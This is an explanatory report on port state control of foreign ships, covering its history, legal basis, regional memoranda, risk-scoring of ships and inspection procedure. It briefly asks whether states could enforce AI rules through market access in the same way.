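# Port state control: enforcing rules through the ports ships enter, and whether market access could do the same for AI

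## What is port state control, and why did ports begin to police foreign ships?

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the authorities of the country whose port they have entered. Inspectors check the ship, its equipment and its crew against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. They record each failure as a deficiency. For serious failures, inspectors can order a detention, which keeps the ship in port until the owner has fixed them.

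Under maritime law, the main responsibility for policing a ship lies with its flag state, which registered the ship and whose law governs it at sea. The port state, whose port the ship enters, comes second. Most coastal countries are both flag states and port states. Ports began inspecting foreign ships because many flag states were policing their ships badly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, intended these inspections as a backup, a "second line of defence" in the words of its overview, *Port State Control*. IMO now considers that they can be extremely effective.

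### Who makes the rules

IMO came into existence in 1958 and now looks after more than 50 conventions and agreements. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which employers and workers sit alongside governments, sets the rules on seafarers' working lives. Four conventions matter most for inspections:

- SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (1974), covers a ship's structure, fire protection, lifeboats and navigation.
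- MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (1973, modified in 1978), limits what ships may discharge, from oil and sewage to exhaust gases.
- STCW, the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (1978), sets the qualifications that officers and crew must hold.
- The Maritime Labour Convention (2006), the ILO's contribution, deals with contracts, pay, accommodation and medical care.

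Governments can update these rules fairly quickly. A technical amendment to SOLAS takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments whose fleets together make up half the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Under the older procedure, two thirds of the members had to accept a change, and none of the amendments that IMO adopted to the previous version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances.

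"The Organization itself has no powers to enforce conventions", according to *Conventions*, IMO's guide to how the treaties work. IMO cannot fine an owner, hold a ship or punish a government that neglects its duties. Its closest power to enforcement is under STCW, which since 1997 has allowed it to vet member states' training and certification systems. The ILO likewise has no court or sanctions of its own. Enforcement therefore falls to governments. A government that joins a convention agrees to write it into national law and apply it to the ships on its own register by surveying them, issuing their certificates and punishing offences they commit on the high seas.

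### Why flag states fail at it

IMO concedes in *Implementation, Control and Coordination* that some governments lack the expertise, experience and resources to do this work well. It also says that accident and detention rates differ sharply between flags with a well-staffed maritime administration and flags without one. IMO set up a special sub-committee on the problem in 1992, a decade after European ports had begun to act on it.

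Lack of capacity is harder to fix because shipowners can choose a flag other than their own country's. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 of those flew the Greek flag, according to UN figures reported by the newspaper To Vima. At the start of 2026, owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets, but the largest registers were those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, according to *Maritime and other transport*, a statistical summary by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. A register that accepts foreign-owned ships with few questions about nationality is called an open registry. Critics call it a flag of convenience when the owner has little connection with the state and registers there for lower costs or lighter rules. The ten largest open registries hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, and Liberia alone holds 18.1%, according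 to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* by ISL, a German shipping research institute.

The practice goes back to about 1920, when American owners began moving ships to Panama's registry, partly to avoid new US laws on crews' hours and safety. States that offer their flags earn money from the ships they attract. When Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, set up the Liberian registry in 1948 as a joint venture with the Liberian government, Liberia received a quarter of the revenue. If such a state enforces the rules strictly, owners can take their ships, and the fees, elsewhere. Legal scholars call the result a race to the bottom, in which states compete for ships by not applying costly standards.

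Many flag states also authorise private bodies, called recognised organisations in maritime law, to survey ships and issue certificates in the state's name. Most of these bodies are classification societies, companies that write technical standards for hulls and machinery and certify ships against them. Some flag states delegate nearly all of this work, while others, such as Germany, delegate only narrow tasks, according to *Classification societies* by Deutsche Flagge, the German flag administration. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, so a surveyor who finds too many faults may lose the society a customer.

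How much damage this does depends on the society. More than 50 organisations offer classification, but members of the main trade association, IACS, class over 90% of the tonnage in international trade, as IACS estimates in *Classification what why how* (2022). In 2025, inspectors in Asia and the Pacific detained ships certified by DNV, a large Norwegian-based society, in 2.3% of 7,914 inspections, and ships certified by the much smaller Union Bureau of Shipping in 14.7% of 225, according to the Tokyo MoU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. The inspectors held the society itself responsible for only 12 of the Union Bureau's 33 detentions, so part of the gap probably reflects which owners go to which society.

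Some open registries have good records. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' own association, scores flags on 19 criteria, and the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each have at most one negative mark in the latest edition, as MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reported. The association represents owners who use these flags, but European port inspectors, who have no such stake, also put all five in their best category. Panama's record is weaker in Asia, where inspectors detained its ships in 4.5% of inspections in 2025, against a regional average of 3.5%. But because owners are free to choose a flag, an owner whose ship can't pass a serious survey can usually find a registry that doesn't require one.

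### From The Hague to Paris

European ports first worked together to check the living and working conditions of crews. In 1978 eight states around the North Sea signed the Hague Memorandum, agreeing to inspect these conditions on visiting ships against ILO Convention 147, a 1976 treaty on minimum standards in merchant shipping. The Paris MoU (2021), the organisation that grew out of this agreement, counts it as the first step towards harmonised inspections.

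On 16 March 1978, just as the Hague Memorandum was about to take effect, the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany, broke into three and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. *History • Mission*, from the German administration Deutsche Flagge, attributes the accident to a breakdown of the steering gear, together with insufficient monitoring of the ship's technical condition, poor crew training and faults in safety management on board. A flag state's surveys ought to catch such problems. The memorandum dealt mainly with seafarers' living and working conditions, so it would have done little about a worn-out steering gear.

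Public anger in Europe pushed governments towards a broader agreement, according to the Paris MoU's *History*. Ministers met in December 1980, and on 26 January 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. It covered safety at sea and pollution as well as living and working conditions, and took effect on 1 July 1982. Inspectors at first checked ships against seven IMO and ILO conventions, according to an anniversary notice from the Paris MoU (2022).

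Several of the founders, including Greece and Norway, had large shipping interests of their own. They agreed to inspect each other's ships as well as Liberia's.

### What the memorandum does

A memorandum (MoU) of this sort is an agreement between maritime authorities, the government bodies that run shipping safety, rather than a treaty between states. The Paris MoU describes itself as an "administrative agreement", and this status has probably made it easier to change. Its 46th amendment took effect in July 2025, according to *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, and a new authority can join if it has enough trained inspectors and its state has ratified the relevant conventions.

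The memorandum adds no new rules for ships. An amended text, in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982), lists seventeen existing conventions and protocols, and each authority applies only those that are in force and that its own state has joined. The authorities accept in the preamble that the main responsibility still lies with the flag state. They promise each other to inspect foreign ships without discriminating by flag, to meet a yearly inspection commitment and to share what they find. They also agree to treat ships from states that have not joined a convention no more favourably than other ships.

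One clause deals with the conflict of interest in private surveys. Inspectors may not have a commercial interest in the port or the ships they board, or work for the organisations that issue ships' certificates. The owner of a detained ship pays for the inspection, but doesn't choose the public authority that charges for it.

Ports needed an agreement, even though each could already inspect ships, because owners of bad ships could avoid a strict port by using another down the coast. The strict port would lose the trade, and the ship would still be sailing. The authorities evidently had this in mind, since the agreement's preamble refers to the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. Common rules remove most of the advantage of switching ports. Ports also share inspection records, and the French administration built the first database for them, so that an inspector in one country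 could look up what a colleague in another had found. Well-run ships benefit too, because ports that trust each other's results need not all inspect the same vessel.

### The spread to other regions

In 1986 ministers of the Paris group urged other regions to take similar steps, and IMO later adopted a resolution promoting regional agreements. Authorities in Asia and the Pacific signed the Tokyo MoU on 1 December 1993, and it took effect on 1 April 1994. There are now nine regional agreements: the Paris and Tokyo MoUs, the Viña del Mar Agreement in Latin America, the Abuja MoU in West and Central Africa, the Riyadh MoU in the Persian Gulf, and memoranda for the Caribbean, the Black Sea, the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean.

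The United States belongs to none of these groups. Its Coast Guard inspects foreign ships under its own regime, but it attends Paris and Tokyo meetings as an observer and has joined both groups in reporting underperforming flags to IMO.

The Paris MoU has grown from fourteen authorities to 28, including Russia's, which the others suspended in May 2022. Its members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found deficiencies in 9,879 of them. They detained ships in 688 cases, or 4.18% of inspections, and temporarily banned 19 ships from the region's ports, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025*. The Tokyo MoU's 22 members carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, the most in its history, and inspected about two thirds of the ships that visited the region. They detained ships in 1,255 cases, or 3.53% of inspections. Inspectors choose ships partly by how risky they look, so these rates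 don't measure the average condition of ships in either region.

Within Tokyo's total, detention rates also vary widely between members. China made 28% of the inspections and ordered 55% of the detentions. Indonesia detained 37 ships in 3,736 inspections, while Singapore detained 45 in a seventh as many.

### Registries among the inspectors

Panama, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu are full members of the Tokyo MoU, but they are better known for registering ships than for receiving them. The MoU's figures for 2025 show how uneven these two roles are.

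| Member | Inspections it made in its own ports | Inspections of ships under its flag, by all members | Detentions of ships under its flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama (Pacific ports only) | 183 | 9,824 | 446 |
| Marshall Islands | 12 | 3,484 | 84 |
| Vanuatu | 4 | 34 | 3 |

Panama's flag alone accounted for more than a quarter of the ships that Tokyo MoU inspectors boarded and more than a third of those they detained. Membership gives these states a seat on the committee that oversees the regime and approves the guidelines for inspectors, so they have some say in how ports treat ships under their flags. They have also formally accepted the inspections by joining. Malta, one of the five largest open registers, similarly joined the Paris MoU in 2006.

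Port states are governments, and no outside body can compel them to do their part. Leclercq's 2022 law article, *Outsourcing Enforcement*, uses the pandemic as a test. The Maritime Labour Convention obliges port states to let seafarers ashore for medical care and crew changes, but many ports refused, and at the peak some 600,000 seafarers were stranded at sea. In April 2020 one port state turned away a sailor who had suffered a stroke and told the captain to try another country's port more than 600 kilometres away. No other state intervened. Leclercq argues that states will enforce shared rules according to their own priorities and overlook breaches they commit themselves. The pandemic was an extreme case, and it concerned what ports owe to seafarers rather than faults in ships. Routine inspections by Tokyo MOU members fell from 31,372 in 2019 to 19,416 in 2020, but had nearly recovered by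 2023. Still, the episode fits the rest of the system, which works to the extent that port states find it in their interest.

AI developers also answer first to the state where they are based, which may have lax rules or stay out of any AI treaty. The states whose residents buy or use the developers' products are somewhat like ports. Could those states enforce common rules by allowing only compliant developers into their markets, and would this work as well as it has for ships?

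## By what right can a port hold a ship whose flag state never joined the treaty?

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. While Costa Rica stayed out of MARPOL, the pollution convention, it had no duty under the treaty to survey its ships. But a Dutch inspector could still board a Costa Rican ship in Rotterdam, check it against MARPOL and refuse to let it leave, because legally the inspector was applying Dutch rules on Dutch territory.

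### The port as territory

Ryngaert and Ringbom (2016) set out the argument in their introduction to a journal issue on the powers of port states. A port is part of its state's territory, and the state is sovereign there. Foreign ships have no general right to enter, so the state may turn them away. It may therefore also take the milder step of admitting them on conditions. Once inside, a ship must obey local law, just as a foreign tourist must. This reasoning does not depend on which treaties the flag state has joined.

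Lawyers used to disagree about whether customary international law gave merchant ships a right to enter foreign ports. They now generally agree that it doesn't, according to the legal scholar Kopela in *Port-state Jurisdiction, Extraterritoriality and the Protection of Global Commons*. Ships in distress are the usual exception, and several provisions on port states apply only to a ship that is "voluntarily" in port.

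But a state doesn't gain the right to punish a ship for everything it has done just because the ship is in its port. International lawyers separate the power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the power to enforce them (enforcement jurisdiction), and a state may enforce only rules that it had the power to make. The ship's presence in port makes enforcement possible but, as Kopela points out, doesn't justify the rule itself.

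A port state can clearly make rules about what happens in the port. It can usually make rules about a ship's construction, equipment and crewing too, because a defect such as a cracked hull is still present when the ship is in port. Rules about what the ship did in mid-ocean are harder to justify. If the act has no link to the port state's territory or waters, the state needs another basis, such as a treaty.

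### What the Law of the Sea Convention allows

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) has been in force since 1994. Its drafters gave little thought to port states, and it has no chapter on them, but five of its articles are relevant here.

| Article | Making or enforcing rules | What a port state may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25(2) | Enforcing | Take the steps needed to stop ships from breaching its conditions of entry | Covers ships heading for its ports or internal waters |
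| 211(3) | Making | Set its own anti-pollution conditions for entering port | It must publish them and notify IMO |
| 218 | Enforcing | Investigate and prosecute discharges that a visiting ship made outside the port state's own waters | The discharge must have broken international rules |
| 219 | Enforcing | Stop an unseaworthy ship from sailing if it threatens the marine environment (a duty, as far as practicable) | The ship may leave once the owner has fixed the fault |
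| 226 | Limits on enforcing | Check a ship's papers, and inspect the ship itself if there is reason to | No delay longer than the investigation needs |

Article 211 generally limits coastal states to applying accepted international standards when they regulate pollution from foreign ships in their exclusive economic zones, which reach up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Paragraph 3, which covers ports, has no such limit. Kopela concludes that port entry conditions can be stricter than anything governments have agreed at IMO.

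Article 226 protects shipowners. Inspectors investigating pollution must start with the certificates and other papers. They may inspect the ship itself if they have clear grounds to think its condition doesn't match the papers, if the papers can't confirm or rule out a suspected violation, or if valid papers are missing. If they find a violation, they must release the ship promptly once the owner posts a bond or similar security, but may refuse if the ship would pose an unreasonable threat to the environment. Other articles forbid discrimination between flags and make states liable for losses they cause by unlawful or excessive enforcement.

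The convention is itself a treaty, and some states, including the United States, have never joined it. But most of a port's authority comes from sovereignty over territory and would exist without the convention. The preamble to the United Nations text also leaves matters the convention does not regulate to general international law. Article 218, however, lets a state prosecute acts committed outside its territory, so the legal basis for that power is probably weaker against a ship whose flag state has not joined the convention.

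### No more favourable treatment

Territorial sovereignty explains why a port state may apply MARPOL to a non-party's ship. Clauses in the shipping treaties go further and require it to do so:

- Under Article 5(4) of MARPOL, parties must apply its requirements to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that "no more favourable treatment is given to such ships".
- Article X of STCW, the convention on crew qualifications, covers inspections in port. Under its fifth paragraph, parties must apply the article so that ships of non-parties get "no more favourable treatment" than ships of parties.
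- Under Article V(7) of the Maritime Labour Convention, members must carry out their duties so that ships of states that have not ratified "do not receive more favourable treatment" than ships of states that have.

SOLAS, the main safety convention, has a similar clause in its later protocols.

These clauses place duties on the port state. Before Costa Rica joined MARPOL, it had no duties under the treaty, but the Netherlands owed the other parties a duty to treat Costa Rican ships as strictly as those parties' own ships. The clauses therefore don't conflict with the principle that treaties can't bind non-parties. For the same reason, they can't make a non-party do a flag state's work, such as surveying its fleet or prosecuting a captain.

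The clause is meant to stop ships of non-ratifying states from gaining a competitive advantage, according to Lo Piccolo's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause*, a help page of the Bahamas' flag administration. Without such clauses, a registry could stay out of every expensive convention and draw ships away from registries that had joined. Because ports apply the clause, an owner gains little from a non-party's flag if the ship has to call at parties' ports. Parties can't apply it to a ship that trades only between non-parties.

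### A ship without a certificate

Costa Rica joined MARPOL on 27 November 2025, and the convention took effect for it on 27 February 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships*). Suppose a large Costa Rican cargo ship had called at Rotterdam in January 2026.

MARPOL requires a ship whose flag state never joined the convention to carry an International Oil Pollution Prevention Certificate, which shows that a surveyor has checked its equipment for handling oily waste. The ship can't have one, because the convention doesn't allow anyone to issue this certificate to a non-party's ship. Inspectors normally stop after checking the papers if they are in order and nothing on board looks wrong, but the lack of a valid certificate is itself a reason to inspect the ship more closely.

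It would make no sense to insist on a document that the owner had no way of getting, so the inspector checks whether the ship's equipment and practices meet the MARPOL standard in substance. EU law on port state control takes this approach and requires "substantial compliance" from non-parties' ships before they sail, as Kopela notes. The inspector checks, for example, that the oil filter works and that the log of oil operations matches what is in the tanks. A survey report from a classification society would help the captain's case, though the inspector needn't accept it as proof. A ship with a working filter and accurate records can go. If the filter is broken, the inspector can detain the ship until the owner has repaired the filter, or allow the ship to sail only as far as a suitable repair yard.

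Costa Rica could protest, but it would have to argue that the Netherlands may not apply its own pollution law in Rotterdam.

In practice, ports treat a non-party's ship slightly worse than a party's. Under the United Nations convention, states must accept certificates issued under the international rules as evidence of a ship's condition unless they have clear grounds for doubt. The Costa Rican ship has no such certificate, so its crew must prove its condition at each port. After February 2026 its owner could obtain one and expect shorter inspections, which gives shipowners a reason to want their flag state to join.

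Inspectors work from guidance that IMO updates every two years. The current edition took effect on 1 January 2026 and isn't mandatory, but regional groups such as the Paris and Tokyo MoUs use it widely, according to MaritimeCyprus' *IMO* (2026). The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026), a notice to the industry, warns that the new edition leaves much less tolerance for "paper compliance". If inspectors do come to trust certificates less, ships without them should be at less of a disadvantage.

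### Discharges on the high seas

Agreed international standards are the least controversial rules for a port to enforce. Governments have accepted them at IMO, and most of the faults that inspectors look for are present while the ship is in port. Ryngaert and Ringbom note that states have seldom gone to court over port states' powers of any kind.

Article 218 of the United Nations convention allows a port state to prosecute a tanker that washes out its tanks far from land and then sails into port, even if the oil never comes near the port state's coast. If the discharge took place in another state's waters, the port state generally needs a request from that state, from the flag state or from a state that the pollution has damaged or threatened, unless the port state's own waters are at risk. The flag state can take over the case by bringing its own charges within six months, unless the coastal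 state suffered major damage or the flag state has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules. The only penalty for an offence on the high seas is a fine.

States rarely use this power. Ryngaert and Ringbom attribute this to self-interest, because the port state pays for the prosecution while others get most of the benefit, and a strict port may lose traffic. Since 2005, the EU has required its members to at least inspect ships they suspect of high-seas discharges.

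Prosecutors have found it easier to pursue illegal oil dumping through the ship's records. Ships must keep an oil record book, and a captain who has dumped oil illegally will often have falsified it. Presenting a false record to an inspector is an offence committed in port, so the port state can prosecute it as an ordinary territorial crime. Other governments have objected surprisingly little.

### A port's own stricter rules

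In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. The US Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers trading to the United States to have double hulls, with a second layer of steel between the cargo and the sea. The Act also barred single-hulled tankers from US ports in stages between 1995 and 2015. MARPOL didn't require double hulls at the time, so the United States was prepared to exclude ships that met every international standard.

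A tanker can't add a second hull just for voyages to the United States, so an owner who wanted the option of carrying oil for US importers had to order a double-hulled ship, wherever it was built and whatever flag it would fly. In 1992 governments at IMO amended MARPOL to require double hulls, or an equivalent design, on new tankers. Similarly, after the Erika and Prestige tanker disasters off France and Spain, the EU accelerated its own phase-out of single hulls in July 2003, and IMO adopted matching amendments that December.

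The law is less clear on how far a port may enforce its own rules. In *Sellers v Maritime Safety Inspector* (1998), a captain had left a New Zealand port without clearance. Officials had refused it because his vessel lacked a radio and an emergency beacon that New Zealand required but international rules didn't. New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled for the captain, holding that a port state has no general power to impose its own equipment standards on foreign ships if those standards are to take effect on the high seas. Kopela reports that several scholars think the court was wrong, because the breach takes place in port. A Swedish court, by contrast, allowed Helsingborg in 2006 to set its own requirements on ferries' nitrogen oxide emissions. Those ferries called there regularly, and the emissions at issue were in the port itself.

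Many lawyers would have found it easier to defend New Zealand if it had refused the Nimbus entry. A state that refuses entry only withholds something the ship had no right to, whereas a detention or a fine is a punishment and needs a firmer legal basis. Ryngaert and Ringbom call this a paradox, because a ban from every EU port can cost an owner far more than a fine.

### The objections

Critics of rules like the Oil Pollution Act say that shipping depends on uniform standards, because a ship may visit a dozen countries in a year and can't be built to a dozen designs. Defenders reply that unilateral rules have often sped up slow negotiations. The double-hull rules fit this account. So do California's limits on sulphur in marine fuel, which applied within 24 miles of its coast and which shipowners challenged in court without success. In 2010 IMO adopted a North American emission control area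 with the same standard. But these rules all came from very large markets, and they are the ones that succeeded, so they give little reason to think that a small port state could do the same.

Another objection is that when Australia or the EU sets conditions that a ship can meet only by behaving in a certain way on the high seas, it is in effect governing conduct there, where the flag state is supposed to have exclusive authority. The usual reply is that nobody has to enter the port. The European Court of Justice took roughly this view in *Poulsen*, a 1992 case about a Panamanian-registered ship carrying salmon caught on the high seas. The court accepted that a salmon treaty could not bind a non-member's ship, but the EU had put similar limits into its own law and could apply them once the ship was in a member state's port.

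If states push that reply far enough, it justifies too much, because a government could make it an offence to enter port after doing almost anything, anywhere. Australia came close to this in the Torres Strait, an international waterway where it wanted ships to take a local pilot. Other states protested that ships have a right of passage, and Australia settled for enforcing the rule only against ships that call at its ports, even if the call comes on a later voyage. The United States accepted this as a condition of entry. Singapore objected that a right of passage means little if using it can lead to prosecution at the next Australian port.

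The legal limits on such claims are loose. A port state should have a substantial connection with what it regulates, act reasonably and avoid abusing its rights, but Ryngaert and Ringbom concede that such broad tests give little guidance and let states interpret them in their own favour. Protests from other states probably do more to restrain port states. The EU, for example, has required foreign fishing vessels to run satellite trackers in its waters but not on the high seas.

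Shipowners can also appeal to older treaties on port access. A 1923 convention on maritime ports obliges its parties to treat each other's ships equally in entering and using ports, and many bilateral commercial treaties contain similar promises. But equal treatment doesn't exempt a ship from the rules. A port that applies MARPOL to ships of every flag is treating them equally, and a no-more-favourable-treatment clause requires little more than that.

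Trade law is a more serious constraint, and it may also limit what importing states can demand of AI developers. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules protect freedom of transit and restrict import bans, and a government that loses a WTO case can face retaliation. The rules have exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources. A port measure is more likely to qualify if it implements an international agreement, or at least follows a real attempt to negotiate one, and if it doesn't shield local industry. Enforcing MARPOL against a non-party's ships fits these conditions well, but enforcing a standard the port state set on its own may not.

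### Law or market power?

Two fishing disputes tested how much these arguments count when governments disagree. Both concerned fish caught outside the port state's waters. The EU was the port state in one and opposed the port state in the other.

Chile closed its ports to vessels, mostly Spanish, that broke its conservation rules while catching swordfish on the high seas next to its zone. The EU complained to the WTO in 2000 and argued before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that Chile was imposing unilateral rules on the high seas. Chile replied that it had a sovereign right to enforce conservation measures in its own ports. The two sides reached a provisional arrangement in 2001, and the tribunal closed the case in 2009 without deciding it.

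In 2013 the EU closed its ports to herring and mackerel caught by vessels from the Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of Denmark. The islands had left a joint plan for sharing out herring and set themselves a much larger quota. The EU was now relying on the kind of port power it had contested in Chile's case. Denmark, an EU member, had to bring cases against the EU on the islands' behalf, at the WTO and under the Law of the Sea Convention. The Faroes accepted a lower catch for 2014 and the EU lifted its measures, again without a ruling.

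Ryngaert and Ringbom see little in this beyond power politics. They argue that port states use their powers when it serves their interests and they expect to get away with it, and that they succeed most often when ships have few other places to go. The herring dispute fits this view well, since the Faroes live largely from exporting fish and settled within about a year of losing access to EU ports. The swordfish dispute fits it less well. Chile was much the weaker party, yet it had kept its ports closed for almost a decade before the provisional arrangement, and the EU never obtained a judgment against it. The EU could also distinguish the two cases, since the Faroes had walked out of a shared plan. Law did not decide either outcome, but it gave each side arguments, and the threat of a ruling may have made both sides readier to settle.

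A court victory doesn't guarantee that a rule will be enforced. From 2012 the EU required airlines to hold permits for the carbon emissions of any flight to or from its airports, including the parts flown outside Europe. The European Court of Justice upheld the law in December 2011 because the aircraft were physically in EU territory when they landed. The United States, China and others objected strongly, and in 2013 the EU suspended the requirement for flights to and from other continents.

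Weaker states can sometimes make up for their lack of power by working together. Ryngaert and Ringbom cite several African countries that shared information, with help from an NGO, and stopped a South Korean-flagged vessel from fishing illegally. A 2009 fisheries agreement now gives port states a common set of measures for such cases.

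## How are ships chosen for inspection, and what happens to those that fail?

Until 2011, each member of the Paris MoU had to inspect 25% of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Inspectors had a scoring system, the Target Factor, to help them choose, but a state could still meet its quota without inspecting some of the worst ships in its ports.

In 2011 the members replaced these national quotas with a joint commitment to inspect every ship that visits the region, at intervals that depend on how risky the ship looks. The UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a notice from a mutual insurer for shipowners, told owners that their ships would be classed as low, standard or high risk, with fewer inspections for good ships and more for bad ones.

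The members divide the work according to traffic. Each year they estimate how many inspections the region needs, using the average of the previous three years, and a state that receives a tenth of the traffic makes about a tenth of the inspections. In practice, states miss some of the ships they must inspect. EU law will soon let a state miss 10% of these ships, or up to 40% if more of them arrive than its share of the work can cover.

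The scoring rules are also about to change. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024) rewrites the points table that EU members use. It entered into force on 5 January 2025, and members have until 6 July 2027 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024). The Paris MoU (2026) is preparing matching changes for that date so that its members outside the EU, such as Norway and the UK, follow the same rules. Until then, the older table applies.

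### Scoring a ship

A ship collects points for features that inspectors associate with risk, and five or more points make it a high-risk ship. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists the points now in use, and the last column below shows those in the new directive.

| Factor | What earns points | Points now | Points from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 1 |
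| Age | More than 12 years | 1 | 1 |
| Flag | Black List, medium risk | 1 | 2 for any flag on a new "low performance" list |
| Flag | Black List, any higher risk | 2 | 2 for any flag on a new "low performance" list |
| Recognised organisation | Low or very low performance | 1 | 1 |
| Company running the ship | Low or very low performance | 2 | 2 |
| Detentions | Two or more in the past 36 months | 1 | 1 |
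| All deficiencies | More than six in any one inspection in the past 36 months | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental deficiencies | More than two in any one inspection in the past 36 months | 0 | 1 |

The Black List consists of the flags with the worst detention records. The Paris MoU also rates recognised organisations on their detentions, and companies on both their detentions and their deficiencies.

The points ships get for their type don't match detention rates very well. In 2025, 2.7% of oil tanker inspections and 1.4% of gas carrier inspections under the Paris MoU led to detention, according to its annual report. For general cargo ships, which get no points for type, the rate was 6.8%. The points for tankers probably reflect how much harm an accident could do rather than how likely inspectors are to find faults.

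The new table halves the weight of ship type and gives more weight to a ship's own record. Under the present rules, a 20-year-old general cargo ship with one of the worst flags and a poor classification society has four points and counts as standard risk. After July 2027, a single inspection with seven deficiencies would give it a fifth point.

To count as low risk, a ship has to pass every one of a separate set of tests:

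- Its flag is on the White List, for flags with few detentions, and the flag state has undergone an IMO audit.
- Its recognised organisation has a high rating and official recognition in the region.
- The company that runs it has a high rating.
- Inspectors in the region have visited it at least once in the past 36 months, found no more than five deficiencies on any visit and never detained it.

The directive replaces the audit with a requirement that the flag state has ratified every IMO and ILO convention on the EU's inspection list. The list includes recent agreements, such as the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, which took effect in June 2025. A flag state that has not ratified every convention on the list will no longer be able to offer owners the lightest inspection schedule, however good its detention record.

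### How often inspectors come

Each class has a window for its next inspection. Once the window opens, a port may inspect the ship, and once it closes, the next port in the region must inspect it. As the Hong Kong Marine Department explained to shipowners, on 1 January 2014 the Tokyo MoU introduced a scheme modelled on the Paris one, but with much shorter windows.

| Ship's class | Paris MoU window after the last inspection | Tokyo MoU window after the last inspection |
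|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5 to 6 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Standard risk | 10 to 12 months | 5 to 8 months |
| Low risk | 24 to 36 months | 9 to 18 months |

Some events override this timetable. Port authorities in the Paris region must inspect a ship that ran aground on its way in, is accused of illegal discharge, or has lost its classification for safety reasons since its last inspection. They must also immediately inspect any ship they can't find in their database. They can decide whether to inspect after less serious warnings, such as a complaint from a crew member or a report from a pilot.

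A ship's class also affects how thorough the inspection is. High-risk ships get an "expanded" inspection, the fullest kind. So do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old, whatever their class. Inspectors give other ships a shorter check first and go further only if they find a reason to.

### What a better flag does for a bad ship

For example, a ten-year-old oil tanker might fly the flag of Comoros, which the Paris MoU rates as very high risk, and have certificates from a low-performing classification society. The company that runs it has a medium rating, and no port has detained the ship in the past three years. It gets two points for its type, two for its flag and one for its classification society. The total of five makes it a high-risk ship.

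If the owner persuades Panama, a White List flag, to register the tanker, the two flag points disappear. With three points left, it becomes a standard-risk ship, although nobody has repaired anything on board. Even Palau's flag would be enough, because although Palau is on the Black List too, it is in the medium-risk band, which adds only one point.

This helps the owner a good deal, because the ship can expect a shorter examination about once a year instead of a full one about every six months. But a better flag alone can't make the tanker low risk, because its classification society and company would still fail the tests. The owner also gains less once the ship is more than 12 years old, because it then gets the full examination under any flag.

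Under the new table, the same tanker flying the Comoros flag would have only four points, assuming Comoros goes onto the low-performance list. It would count as standard risk until it was old enough to get a fifth point.

The Tokyo MoU classes a ship as high risk at only four points. In the scheme that began in 2014, a tanker got two points for its type but only one for a Black List flag. If the Tokyo lists rated the tanker's flag and classification society as badly as the Paris lists do, it would have exactly four points, and a better flag would again take it below the threshold. The scheme also added a point for each inspection in the past three years that found more than five deficiencies, so a ship with several bad inspections could become high risk whatever its flag.

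### From arrival to detention

Suppose the tanker, still under the Comoros flag, is heading for Le Havre seven months after its last inspection in the Paris region. The captain, operator or agent must announce its arrival at least 24 hours ahead, or on leaving the previous port if the voyage is shorter than that. The Paris MoU used to require 72 hours' notice from ships due for an expanded inspection, but it dropped this rule because authorities could already see expected arrival times in their shared database.

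The French authority looks up the tanker and finds that its inspection is overdue. It has to inspect the ship, although it may leave the job to another port in the region if that port agrees to do it within 15 days.

Inspectors are usually former ships' officers, naval architects or engineers. The 2018 version of the memorandum, published by the Centre for International Law, also requires at least a year's experience of ship surveys or supervised inspections. Inspectors start with the ship's papers. The directive lists 56 certificates and other documents they should check where they apply, from the tonnage certificate to the records of the crew's hours of rest. The inspectors then look over the bridge, decks, engine room, galley and cabins, and check whether the crew has dealt with any faults from the last inspection.

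On a newer standard-risk ship, the inspection ends there if everything seems in order. An inspector can go further only with "clear grounds" for believing that the ship, its crew or their living conditions fall well short of a convention's requirements. Clear grounds include missing or falsified papers, heavy corrosion, key crew members who can't communicate with each other, and a false distress alert that nobody properly cancelled. The inspector then examines the suspect area in depth, along with other areas picked at random from a list of 14.

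Because the tanker is high risk, it gets the expanded inspection anyway. This covers all 14 areas, including the hull, fire safety, lifeboats, cargo handling and living conditions. Inspectors can also ask the crew to show that they can operate the equipment. From 2027, at least two inspectors should carry out the inspection where possible. In Britain, the ship must stay in port until the inspection is finished, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025).

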